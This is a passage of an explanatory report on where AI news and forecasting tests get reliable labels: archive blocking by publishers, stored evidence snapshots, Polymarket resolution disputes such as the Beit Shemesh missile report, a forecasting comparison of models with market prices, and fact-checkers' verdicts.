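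In the next count, in May, Deck and Tameez (2026) found 382 sites that limited the Archive's access, of which 342 were local (*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). Five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States now had sites on the list, including McClatchy, Advance Local and two chains owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital. However, part of the increase came from a wider search. The reporters had added a crawler called Heritrix after confirming that it belonged to the Archive, and had checked sites outside Welsh's database, so some of the 141 additional sites may also have had a block in January.

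The May figure appears to be the latest count, and the dispute is unresolved. In *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026), an appeal published in June, the Internet Archive says its work preserving the news is under threat.

### How a block works

The simplest way for a publisher to block crawlers is to ask them to stay away, using a text file called robots.txt. The file lists crawlers by name and the pages they should not visit. A publisher can use the lines "User-agent: archive.org_bot" and "Disallow: /" to ask one of the Archive's crawlers to stay off the whole site. Crawlers can ignore the file, though many obey it (The Intercept, 2023).

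To block the Archive, a publisher also has to name the right crawler. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* cites a count of 23 major news sites that block "ia_archiverbot", but Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Nieman Lab that his service doesn't use a crawler of that name. USA Today Co.'s papers block two crawlers, and Graham said his service doesn't use one of those either. Nieman Lab tracked the other, archive.org_bot, in both counts.

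Some publishers go further than a request:

| Method | Example | New articles | Copies already saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in robots.txt | USA Today Co.'s papers | Not copied if the crawler obeys | Unaffected by the request itself |
| Hard block, in which the site refuses the crawler's connection | The New York Times | Not copied | Unaffected by the block itself |
| Filtering of article pages from the Archive's search tools | The Guardian | Hidden from the public | Hidden from the public |
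| Exclusion of the whole site from the Wayback Machine | Des Moines Register | Hidden from the public | Hidden from the public |

Whether the Archive hid an article or never copied it affects whether someone can use it to check a label years later. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), The Guardian does not block the crawler, so the Archive may still hold its articles and could show them again if they agreed. Even with an agreement, the Times would have to supply any articles the Archive never copied from its own files.

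Nieman Lab's totals mostly count publishers' requests. Deck and Tameez say only that the publishers are "at least attempting" to limit access, and nobody seems to have measured how many articles are missing as a result.

### The publishers' reasons and the Archive's reply

The Times said it blocks the Archive because "the Wayback Machine provides unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies. Robert Hahn, who runs licensing at The Guardian, worries more about the Archive's API, which lets programs request stored data. He called it "an obvious place to plug their own machines into", but conceded that the Wayback Machine's pages are "less risky" because their data is less well structured, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, is also concerned about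 smaller companies that build AI products.

Publishers also have a commercial reason to block the Archive. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) argues that publishers want to sell their back catalogues to technology companies. Those companies have less reason to pay for articles they can copy from the Archive for free.

Graham calls these concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*. He says the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and that the Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages, filters traffic and watches for new forms of automated copying. By May, no publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken its articles through the Archive. The Guardian said it was acting as a precaution.

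That is weaker evidence in the Archive's favor than it seems. When a company copies a newspaper's article from the Wayback Machine, the request goes to the Archive's computers, so the newspaper's own logs don't record it. Publishers would struggle to confirm the scraping even if it were common. A spokesman for the Times did tell reporters that AI companies were using its articles from the Archive, but The Next Web gives no evidence from him. It does mention a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found Archive data in major AI training sets.

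A reader replying to Graham on Techdirt quoted other awkward facts from the January report. On 12 January the Archive was still inviting everyone to crawl its files in its robots.txt file. In an earlier incident, the Archive twice blocked computers downloading its material in bulk. Graham said the company responsible later apologised, stopped and made a donation.

Calling the publishers' fear "unfounded" goes too far, but a hard block is a poor remedy. It stops the Archive from saving new articles but leaves decades of older ones in place. It also doesn't stop crawlers that ignore robots.txt and visit the newspaper's site directly. Limits on bulk downloading would address the fear more precisely, and the Archive says it is discussing such measures with publishers. The EFF, a digital rights group that supports the Archive, wants the courts to settle the argument over AI training. Several publishers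 are already suing AI companies, but editing robots.txt is much quicker than a lawsuit, which can take years.

### Why tests need stored copies

News sites correct errors, soften claims and remove quotations in published articles, sometimes without a notice. Suppose a test maker reads at noon that a fire killed six people and records "six" as the label. By evening the same page says eight. A chatbot that answers "eight" is marked wrong, and anyone who follows the link will conclude that the test maker misread the page. A copy saved at noon would show that the label matched the article and that the article was out of date. An archived copy could also show whether the wrong label about the Dutch election in LiveNewsBench came from an election-night projection.

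Pages also vanish. In a frequently asked questions page about the blocks, the Internet Archive cites a 2024 study by the Pew Research Center, which found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. If pages disappeared at a constant rate, that would be about 4.7% a year:

Yearly loss = 1 − (1 − 0.38)^(1/10) ≈ 0.047

LiveNewsBench would then lose about 280 of its roughly 6,000 source articles in the first year. This is a rough estimate, because news sites may lose pages faster or slower than the web as a whole.

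The Wayback Machine was an incomplete backup even before the blocks. About a quarter of the pages Pew sampled had disappeared, and Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of those. That leaves about 21 of every 100 sampled pages neither online nor in the Archive. Well-known news articles probably survive more often, since editors and readers save them deliberately. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles.

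Publishers can keep their own copies, but a copy held by someone else is better evidence in a dispute, as Fortune (2026) points out. A newspaper that has quietly changed a figure has a reason not to produce the first version, and may also be unable to find it. Graham recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times telling him that the paper had used material from the Wayback Machine that it could no longer find in its own archives. According to Knibbs (2026), in *The Internet’s Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril*, USA Today relied on the Wayback Machine in an investigation of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, although its owner's papers block the Archive's crawler.

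### An archive that changed its copies

When the Wayback Machine has no copy of a page, many people turn to archive.today. It saves pages at users' request, often including paywalled text, and largely ignores publishers' objections, so it is useful for articles that the Internet Archive cannot save. Nobody outside the site knows for certain who runs it.

In early 2026, code on the site's verification page made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to the website of a blogger who had written about the site's operator. Wikipedia's editors then found the altered pages described earlier. Under the English edition's current guidance, editors should remove a link to the site if the original page is still online with the same content. Otherwise, they should look for a copy in another archive or cite a source that doesn't need an archived copy, such as a printed edition.

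Wikipedia's editors can take their time replacing links to archive.today, but a test maker may have no other copy of a paywalled article. Most of the site's copies are probably faithful, since the known alterations concerned a personal dispute and not the news, but a checker can't tell which ones. LiveNewsBench used text from archive.today among other services, and its labels would be easier to defend if a second archive held the same text.

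Test makers can make changes to their saved copies detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter of the article produces a different string. If a test maker publishes the hashes on the day it builds the test, anyone who later receives the articles can confirm that they are the same files. Hashes can't be used to check that the saved copies matched the original articles, so the test maker would still need to compare a sample with the live pages before publishing.

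### Forecasting tests with frozen evidence

Snapshots also keep news from after the event out of forecasting tests. Live web search does this badly, and *OracleProto* found leaks even in date-filtered results. If the model can read only pages that the test maker saved before the event, none of them can contain the outcome.

*Bench To the Future*, which the forecasting company FutureSearch released in 2025, has several hundred questions with known answers, each with tens of thousands of stored web pages for a model to search. FutureSearch found that the results were comparable to those from forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open. *FutureSim* gives a model stored news articles in the order they appeared, to simulate the passing of time. With either one, researchers can test a new model next year on the same evidence as an old one, provided the new model's training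 cutoff is before the events.

Freezing the evidence limits what a model can find. A good forecaster might look for a shipping timetable or a local paper that nobody thought to save, and its score will then understate its ability. Blocks make such gaps more likely. In January about 21% of the sites in Welsh's database (241 of 1,167) turned away the Archive. If *b* is the share of sites missing from a snapshot and *k* is the number of sites that reported an event, chosen at random, the chance that the snapshot has no report of the event is:

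Chance of no report = *b*^*k*

With *b* at 21%, the chance of losing an event is 21% if one site covered it and 0.04% if five did. These figures assume that each site decides independently whether to block the Archive, but USA Today Co. often owns several papers in a region and has the same rule for all of them, so even two or three local reports may go missing together.

The pages that remain are also less reliable on average. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with about 9% of misinformation sites. If a test maker started with 100 sites of each kind and dropped every site with such a rule, 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites would remain, and the reputable share would fall from 50% to 31%. This example exaggerates the problem, because a site that disallows one AI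 crawler may allow others, and most test makers choose their outlets. But it shows why using whatever a crawler was allowed to copy is a bad way to choose evidence.

Copyright also makes snapshots hard to share. A snapshot is most useful to other researchers if they can download it, but it contains complete articles that the test maker has no right to republish. FutureSearch understandably asks researchers to contact it if they want to use its benchmark, so an outsider who doubts a label has to ask FutureSearch for the evidence.

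### What a paywall does to a test

The Financial Times blocks all bots from its paywalled articles, including bots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Internet Archive. A paywall like this affects a test at three points.

The first is writing the question. A program without a subscription may receive only a headline and two paragraphs, and a model that writes a question from them will miss any qualification that appears later in the article. If the program skips such articles instead, the test will over-represent outlets that are free to read. Business news would be affected most, because many of the specialist publications charge for access.

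Paywalls also affect the chatbot being tested. If the correct answer to a question comes from a subscriber-only article, a chatbot that cannot open the article has to find the same fact elsewhere or guess, while one whose developer has a licence with that publisher can read it there. Two equally good search systems would then get different scores because only one has licensed access. Test makers can reduce the problem by keeping only questions whose answers also appear in a free source, but this again removes stories that a single newspaper uncovered.

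Outside checkers would pay the most per article they use. A researcher who wants to verify 50 labels from 30 paywalled outlets might need 30 subscriptions. At an assumed $10 a month each, one month would cost $300, to read perhaps 50 articles. Most people would check only the labels whose sources are free to read and trust the rest.

### Libraries, databases and paid access

Some collections avoid the dispute because the law or a contract already covers them. In Britain, publishers must let the legal deposit libraries keep copies of what they publish online. Publishers don't control these copies, so they are good evidence of what an article said. But readers can generally see them only on a library's computers, and only one reader in each library can open an item at a time. Under these limits, someone could check a disputed label in an afternoon but could not run a chatbot on the collection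 thousands of times.

Commercial databases such as Factiva and LexisNexis are more practical. They hold dated articles from thousands of publications, including many behind paywalls, and many universities already subscribe. Their contracts usually restrict automated copying, so a test maker would need a separate agreement. The publisher also supplies the text, and a later correction may replace the original version.

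The Archive is trying to get small newspapers to preserve their own work. With two journalism organisations, the Poynter Institute and Investigative Reporters and Editors, it has trained a first group of 33 outlets and aims to reach 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Slashdot's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive*. In June 2026, the partners also held a meeting on local news preservation, whose recommendations appear in the Internet Archive's *National Summit on Local News Preservation Report*. Even 300 newsrooms would be a small share of the 5,400 newspapers left in the United States.

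A Techdirt reader who runs websites suggested another compromise: publishers could send the Archive a private feed of their articles, to be opened after an embargo. Historians would lose little by waiting ten years, but the delay would make the feed useless for testing AI on recent events, because models would have trained on the news long before a checker could read it. The agreement could avoid this by giving a few accredited evaluators early access.

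Evaluators could also pay for access. If publishers charged $1 per article, the 6,000 articles behind LiveNewsBench would cost $6,000, more than eight times its budget. That sum would be trivial for an AI company but might matter to a university group. A cheaper option would be for publishers to include access for independent testers in the licences they sell to AI companies. The companies would then pay to have their own products checked, but the testers' access would depend on a contract that either party could end.

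SPUR, a coalition of publishers, may be a place to write such a clause. It wants common standards for AI licences, and The New York Times joined it in October 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). The newspaper was one of more than 40 new members, along with the news agency AFP and The Economist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

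### Does the licence money pay for reporting?

The known deals are worth a small share of the publishers' revenue. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or about 1% of the Times's revenue. In March 2026 News Corp, which owns the Journal, agreed a licence with Meta reportedly worth up to $50 million a year, or about 0.6% of News Corp's revenue.

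If a reporter costs $150,000 a year, including an editor's time and expenses, the Amazon money could support between 130 and 170 reporters. The reported terms don't require the Times to spend it that way. The money goes into the same accounts as subscription and advertising income, and some of it in effect pays for the company's AI lawsuits, which cost $10.8 million in 2024. The French newspaper Le Monde has gone further than most by promising its journalists a quarter of its income from such deals. The extra pay may persuade some journalists to stay, but it does not by itself lead to coverage of events that would otherwise go unreported.

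Local papers have much less to sell. A weekly that publishes 30 articles a week produces 1,560 a year. Even at a generous $10 an article, a licence would bring in $15,600, well short of one reporter's salary. AI companies also have little reason to negotiate separately with thousands of small publishers. A chain can sell all its papers' articles together, but it can spend the money on anything, including its debts.

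Blocking the Archive costs a local paper almost nothing and might protect some future income, so the chains' decision makes sense for them. But it can hurt test makers, because the only account of a county trial may be on one of the 342 local sites, while national stories nearly always survive somewhere. If that local paper closes and takes its website down, anyone who later checks a test question about the trial will have neither the article nor a copy.

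## Polymarket and the Iran missile report

A prediction market takes bets on a stated event, so somebody has to decide afterwards what happened. Those decisions could supply labels for AI tests even where newspapers have closed or archives can no longer copy them. Polymarket and Kalshi are the two largest prediction markets. In March 2026, a Polymarket bet worth millions of dollars depended on one detail in a newspaper report, and some bettors tried to make the reporter change that detail.

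### A missile outside Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a ballistic missile exploded in woodland about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, wrote on the paper's live blog that it had hit an open area and injured nobody. His sources were the rescue services and video of the explosion. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened next.

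Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted, even if the remains landed and caused damage, so "Yes" could win only if a missile got through. Later that day, a stranger calling himself Aviv emailed Fabian to say that only a piece of an interceptor had fallen and to ask for a correction. Fabian replied that, based on what he knew from the army, it was a warhead. The video also showed an explosion far too large for a fragment.

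More strangers wrote over the next two days with the same request. Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to promise a correction. A journalist at another outlet passed on a similar request from an acquaintance, who turned out to have money on the bet and offered the journalist part of the winnings if Fabian changed the report.

The threats began on the night of 14 March. A man calling himself Haim wrote that if Fabian made "us" lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He described Fabian's neighbourhood and family, and later gave him 90 minutes to change the article. Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was.

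Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts of those involved. Its spokesperson said prediction markets "depend on the integrity of independent reporting".

Fabian considered giving in and changing the report because the detail "doesn't really matter", according to *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He decided against it partly because he expected the bettors to come back with other demands. The detail was unimportant to nearly all his readers, and a reporter would not normally follow it up, but bettors can stake millions of dollars on such a detail.

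### How a bet becomes a result

A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders read its price as a probability, so a "Yes" contract at 40 cents represents a 40% chance (Pew Research Center, 2026). This works because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by trading. If a trader believes the true chance is 55%, each 40-cent contract has an expected gain of 0.55 × $1 − $0.40 = $0.15. Such traders buy, pushing the price up until the gain disappears.

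To decide who gets paid, Polymarket uses UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token settle disputes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) and Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, describe the main steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, a sum of money that backs the proposal.
2. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge it, depending on the settings. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the result.
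3. A first challenge can send the question back for a new proposal, which typically arrives within an hour.
4. A further challenge can lead to a vote among people who have staked UMA tokens. They vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes 48 to 96 hours in all. Voters who chose the wrong answer lose part of their stake.

In the last step, "wrong" means different from the winning vote, because UMA has no higher authority to appeal to. A voter who believes the answer is "Yes" but expects most others to vote "No" therefore has a financial reason to vote "No". UMA's design assumes that voters will expect one another to follow the evidence. Kalshi has its own staff decide instead of holding a vote.

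Nobody in this process has to visit the scene. The voters rely on what other people have published, which in the Beit Shemesh case included Fabian's report, the video and the army's statements. The bettors who wanted a "No" relied on the army's daily summary not mentioning a missile strike.

### A contract at 99.75 cents

The Washington Post's analysis found that only about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that bettors added another $7 million, about 97% of the total, over the following days while the dispute went on. Because the explosion near Beit Shemesh had already happened, these later bettors were predicting how UMA's voters would decide. The Post's total is about half of Fabian's figure, perhaps because the two counts treat repeated trades differently.

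On 15 March "Yes" stood at 99.75%, according to a snapshot in *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026), from the market-tracking site Polyguana, so a "No" contract cost about a quarter of a cent. At that price, 400,000 "No" contracts were worth about $1,000, and they would pay $400,000 if the voters chose "No". Two traders stood to win about that much each. The high price of "Yes" shows that most traders trusted the report, but it also made changing the report extremely profitable.

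Polymarket was still taking bets on 16 March, and no reliable published account seems to give the final result. Judging by the price, "Yes" is much more likely than "No", but a test maker who recorded "Yes" on that basis would be using the bettors' expectations as a label.

### Prices as benchmarks, resolutions as labels

Researchers testing an AI forecaster can use a prediction market in two ways. Before the event, they can compare the model's probability with the market price at the same moment to see whether the model forecasts as well as people with money at stake. After the event, they can use the market's resolution as the label and calculate Brier scores for the model and the market.

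A mistaken price does little harm to a test, but a mistaken resolution does more. If the market gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the market scores poorly and the model has an easier benchmark to beat. Now suppose a model had given a 90% chance that a missile would get through on 10 March. With the label "Yes", that forecast scores 0.01 (lower is better). If Fabian had given in and the voters had chosen "No", it would score 0.81.

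The price is also a forecast of how the contract will resolve, which can differ from what happens. Suppose there is an 80% chance that two countries sign an interim peace agreement, and a 40% chance that voters would count such an agreement as the "permanent" peace named in the rules. If nothing else could produce a "Yes", the contract should cost 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 cents. A model that gives the agreement an 80% chance would look badly wrong compared with that price, even though the price reflects the same 80% chance of an agreement.

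### What people dispute

This example resembles a real dispute. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Bettors in a $345 million market argued over whether it met the contract's requirement of a permanent end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). The agreement committed the two sides to 60 days of talks on a final deal, which *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (NEWSru.co.il, July 2026) treats as a sign that the agreement was temporary. Better reporting could not settle the dispute, because both sides of the bet could read the same text.

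Other disputes concern timing. Bettors had put more than $115 million on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. After he died, they argued about the time of death, and Polymarket had not paid anyone by 3 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026). Kalshi had a similar market but declined to pay out on his removal, citing its policy against bets on a person's death.

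The two companies also disagreed about whether Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl counted as a performance. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket decided it did, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. A test maker could therefore get a label for this question from Polymarket but not from Kalshi.

Sometimes a market's available answers don't fit the event. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but Polymarket's format allowed only one correct outcome, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025).

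Evidence can also arrive after a market has resolved. Traders on one market bet on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any of its bitcoin within a stated period. The market resolved "No", but the company later disclosed a sale in that period. The result may have been reasonable given what outsiders knew at the time, but it would be a wrong answer in an AI test. A test maker who copied it would have to check the company's later disclosures to find the mistake.

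*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case that is hardest to defend. Polymarket users had traded about $7 million of contracts on whether Ukraine would accept a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome, although no qualifying agreement existed. Other users challenged the proposal, but UMA still accepted it. The correct answer was public, so the procedure was at fault.

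### Can someone buy the result?

UMA's designers meant an attack to be unprofitable, because buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than the attacker could win. Liu and colleagues are less confident. Once the outcome of an event is clear, contracts on the losing side become very cheap. If an attacker buys *n* of them at a price of *p* dollars and then gets the vote to go the wrong way, the profit is:

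Profit = *n* × (1 − *p*)

The attack is worthwhile if the attackers gain more from the market than they lose on their tokens. UMA relies partly on the expectation that a corrupt vote would lower the token's value. But larger bets on a particular market raise the possible profit without raising that loss.

Voting power is also concentrated. Dina reports that nine token holders controlled half of it during the dispute over the Iran agreement. A handful of people, most of them anonymous, could therefore decide a very large bet, though this does not show that any of them voted dishonestly. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth is open to manipulation. The minerals case gives the allegation some support.

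Liu and colleagues would accept a disputed market for a vote only if the stake needed to control the vote is at least as large as the possible profit from a wrong result. After the vote, anyone could appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of people who had voted wrongly. In a simulation with past Polymarket data, rewards of up to about $120 per market attracted enough voters for 99% of the accepted markets, under moderate assumptions about how hard the facts are to check. Checking at that price would be expensive for an AI test like LiveNewsBench, which spent about 62 cents on each question, but cheap for a market with millions of dollars at stake. The design would pay people to read the evidence, but it includes no payment to a reporter like Fabian, whose work they would be reading.

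Using language models to settle disputes would cost less. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes them as a layer between automatic acceptance and a human vote. But this would make the labels circular for AI testing, because AI systems would be tested against answers that language models had decided.

### How often results are disputed

Most markets resolve without a dispute. Nechepurenko reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions from public blockchain records and counted 159,447 proposed outcomes and 1,604 disputes, or about one for every hundred proposals. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges in their data were to proposals made before the time set in the rules. If the same is true of Nechepurenko's data, fewer than one proposal in 200 was disputed for any other reason.

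The true share of wrong results could be lower than this, because many challenged proposals end with the right answer, or higher, because an error in a small market may go unchallenged when nobody has enough money at stake to check. As with any other answer key, only a random check of undisputed results would show the true rate.

A test maker can leave out disputed questions and lose very few. But the remaining test may underrepresent ambiguous cases, many of which come from wars and diplomacy, and the chatbot's users will still ask about them.

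### ForecastGym

*ForecastGym* (2026) provides evidence on how accurate the prices are. Tao, Li and Fan compared language models with the market on the same questions at the same moments, and saved what the models were allowed to read.

The first set opened on 14 September 2026 with 150 yes-or-no questions, 104 from Kalshi and 46 from Polymarket, all due to close within two weeks. Tao and colleagues left out questions priced below 10% or above 90%, to keep only those whose outcome was still in doubt, and had a language model remove questions with vague rules. Every two days they sent queries about each open question to four commercial search services and stored the results, about 131,000 in all. Once the outcomes were known, each model read the stored results in order and made a forecast at every step. A filter hid any result that showed the market's price.

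Saving the searches in advance was important. Tao and colleagues repeated some of them for 60 questions after the events, using each service's date filter where it had a suitable one. With one service, the filtered results practically gave away the answer to 92% of the questions. The leaks were mostly final scores, company earnings reports and lists of software changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with these results, far better than any forecaster in the study that had not seen leaked answers. *OracleProto* had found far fewer leaks, so the size of the problem seems to depend heavily on the questions and the search service.

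The table gives the scores for the last forecast before each event, on the 144 questions that had settled.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | On the right side of 50% | Brier score without any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | 71.9% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 65.3% | 0.266 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 64.2% | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 62.8% | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 66.0% | 0.258 |
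| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 59.7% | 0.279 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 |

All the tested models did worse than the market. The difference is like that between a forecaster who always gives 77% to one side and is right 77% of the time, who scores about 0.177, and one who does the same with 68%, who scores about 0.218. Tao and colleagues did not rank GPT-6.1 Sol because it came out after the questions had settled, but the forecasts it made without evidence showed no sign that its training data included the outcomes.

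The models' forecasts also added no useful information to the market price. A blend that gave the market a weight of 80% and the average of four models 20% scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. Simulated bets on the side each model favoured, sold at the next step, lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar.

Most of the gap came from a few kinds of question. The models came within 0.004 of the market on the winners, margins and total scores of sports matches, but fell behind on subjects such as album sales, review scores and awards. In one market, traders bet on whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. No projection in the search results was above 46,000, but traders put the chance at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Some traders were presumably watching sales data that the search services did not return.

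For the forecasts that trailed the market most, failing to find public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading information did. This ratio is only a rough guide, because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models being tested, diagnosed the errors. The effect of changing the search service is firmer evidence, since it moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 between the best and worst of the four ranked models.

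These results cover one batch of questions and five models, so a stronger model with better search could still beat the market. Tao and colleagues also removed the near-certain questions, so the scores are not comparable with those from tests that include easier ones.

### What markets offer a test maker

The market's score of 0.176 supports the main argument for using prices as a benchmark. Researchers can read prices for free at any hour, and prices combine what many traders know.

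Market questions are also written before the event, by people who don't yet know the answer. LiveNewsBench and Daily Oracle take their questions from articles published afterwards, which favours events that happened and that a reporter found interesting. In ForecastGym, 46.5% of the settled questions resolved "Yes", so a model could gain little by always giving the same answer.

The rules can still change after betting opens. Nechepurenko counted 1,570 updates, nearly all of them clarifications by the market's creator. When a clarification applied to a request for a result, about 83% of the time it came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an outcome. A test maker therefore has to save the final rules as well as the original question, or a model may be marked against conditions it was never given.

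The record is also hard to remove. UMA's proposals and disputes are on a public blockchain, so a publisher's robots.txt file has no effect on them. But the chain holds little of the evidence behind a result. Nechepurenko could match only 56% of the questions exactly to Polymarket's own descriptions, and the articles that voters relied on remain on newspaper websites.

Finally, markets reward people who find facts early, such as the album traders or anyone who notices a court filing or a shipping delay before others do. Bettors can also profit from secrets. In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged two people over bets that allegedly drew on classified information about military operations (Michigan Public, 2026). In *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, Overton and Pan (2026) found that bets on the war spiked an hour before the American strikes began.

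A market price that reflects secret information may be more accurate, but it is an unfair benchmark for a model that can read only public sources. On questions about military action, a model could be less accurate than the market even if it had found all the relevant information legally available to it. This matters less for ForecastGym, because 109 of its 150 questions were about sport and culture.

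### Questions that need no reporter

Sports leagues publish their scores, exchanges their prices, central banks their interest rates and election authorities their vote counts. Markets on these facts can settle without relying on journalists. As Liu and colleagues note, software can settle some of these markets automatically from a data feed, but only where the rules need no interpretation.

Such markets make up most of the trading. Monthly volume on the two platforms rose from under $5 billion in mid-2025 to nearly $24 billion in April 2026, mainly because of sport, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). It passed $50 billion in July, helped by the football World Cup, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026). Sport accounts for more than 90% of activity on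 Kalshi. It also made up 92% of the Kalshi questions and 96% of the Polymarket questions that Tao and colleagues considered before they set quotas for other subjects.

Traders bet little on the official figures that matter most to governments. In one August week, economic markets took about $55 million, roughly half a per cent of a total above $10 billion, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Rebounds Above $10 Billion as Politics Surges*. Traders bet $2.7 billion on all the US elections of 2026 (Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026)), about a twentieth of what they bet in July alone.

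Markets on war and diplomacy usually need news reports to settle, and their share of trading varies with the news. In the week ending 1 March 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, geopolitics made up $425.4 million of the $2.4 billion traded on Polymarket, or about 18% (Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026)). No source seems to fully break down trading by type of evidence, but on these figures well over half of it could probably settle without journalism.

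That helps anyone who needs a large supply of fresh labels. It is less useful for testing whether a chatbot is accurate about a war, since a model can be excellent at football results and poor at conflicts. Sport was also where the models in ForecastGym nearly matched the market, so a test with the platforms' natural mix of questions would hide most of the gap between the models and the market. ForecastBench, another forecasting test, takes many of its questions from official data series, and some researchers have proposed markets that pay out without any observed outcome, but neither approach would show a test maker what exploded near Beit Shemesh.

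### When nobody confirms the event

The Beit Shemesh market also had a rule that "No" would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, which matters where reporters are scarce. A market needs some rule like this because it cannot hold people's money forever. A later market in the same series, listed on the data site Struct, counted only strikes that Iran explicitly claimed or that someone confirmed had come from Iranian territory.

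Under such rules, an event that nobody reports produces the same label as an event that never happened. If *h* is the share of questions on which the event happened, and *u* is the share of those events that nobody confirmed in time, then:

Share of false "No" labels = *h* × *u*

Suppose a test has 100 questions, the event happens in 40 of them, and reporters fail to confirm one in ten of those events, so four labels are wrong. A forecaster who knew every outcome in advance would give probabilities of 1 and 0 and score 0.04. Another who lowered the probability from 1 to 0.9 for each of the 40 events, to allow for missing reports, would score 0.036. The test would rank the second forecaster higher because it rewards predicting what reporters will confirm.

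For Israel in wartime, *u* is probably small, since many journalists, soldiers and residents with phones are watching for missiles. It would be larger for a clash in a remote province or a chemical leak in a county without a newspaper. Excluding disputed markets does not remove these errors, because nobody may have grounds to dispute the result if the event went unreported. The market records "No" both when someone looked and found nothing and when nobody looked, so a test maker would have to separate the two cases.

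## Fact-checkers after Meta ended its US programme

Fact-checkers are journalists who examine public claims, such as a line in a speech or the caption on a shared video, and publish a verdict. Researchers use these verdicts as labels. A fact-check, unlike a market's "No", normally shows that somebody looked into the matter, because the article sets out what its writer searched for and found. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used to pay for much of this work but began to withdraw in January 2025.

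### From a claim to a label

According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checker chooses a claim, collects evidence, decides on a verdict and writes an article, which editors then review. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the field, must document their sources so that other people can repeat the check. This documentation makes a fact-check easier to inspect than most news stories.

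Many fact-checkers add a ClaimReview tag to their articles' web pages. The tag gives the claim, the person who made it and the verdict in a form that software can read, so a researcher can collect thousands of verdicts without copying them by hand. In *2025 census*, Ryan (2025) reports about 38,000 tagged articles in the first five months of 2025, 6% fewer than a year earlier but still about 250 a day. Datasets for testing AI can be much smaller, such as the 901 claims from late 2025 on which He and colleagues tested six models.

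Fact-checkers use different verdict scales, and a test maker who combines them often reduces everything to true or false. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It lists these verdicts on statements by President Trump beneath Jacobson's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (2026), an article about the field's annual conference:

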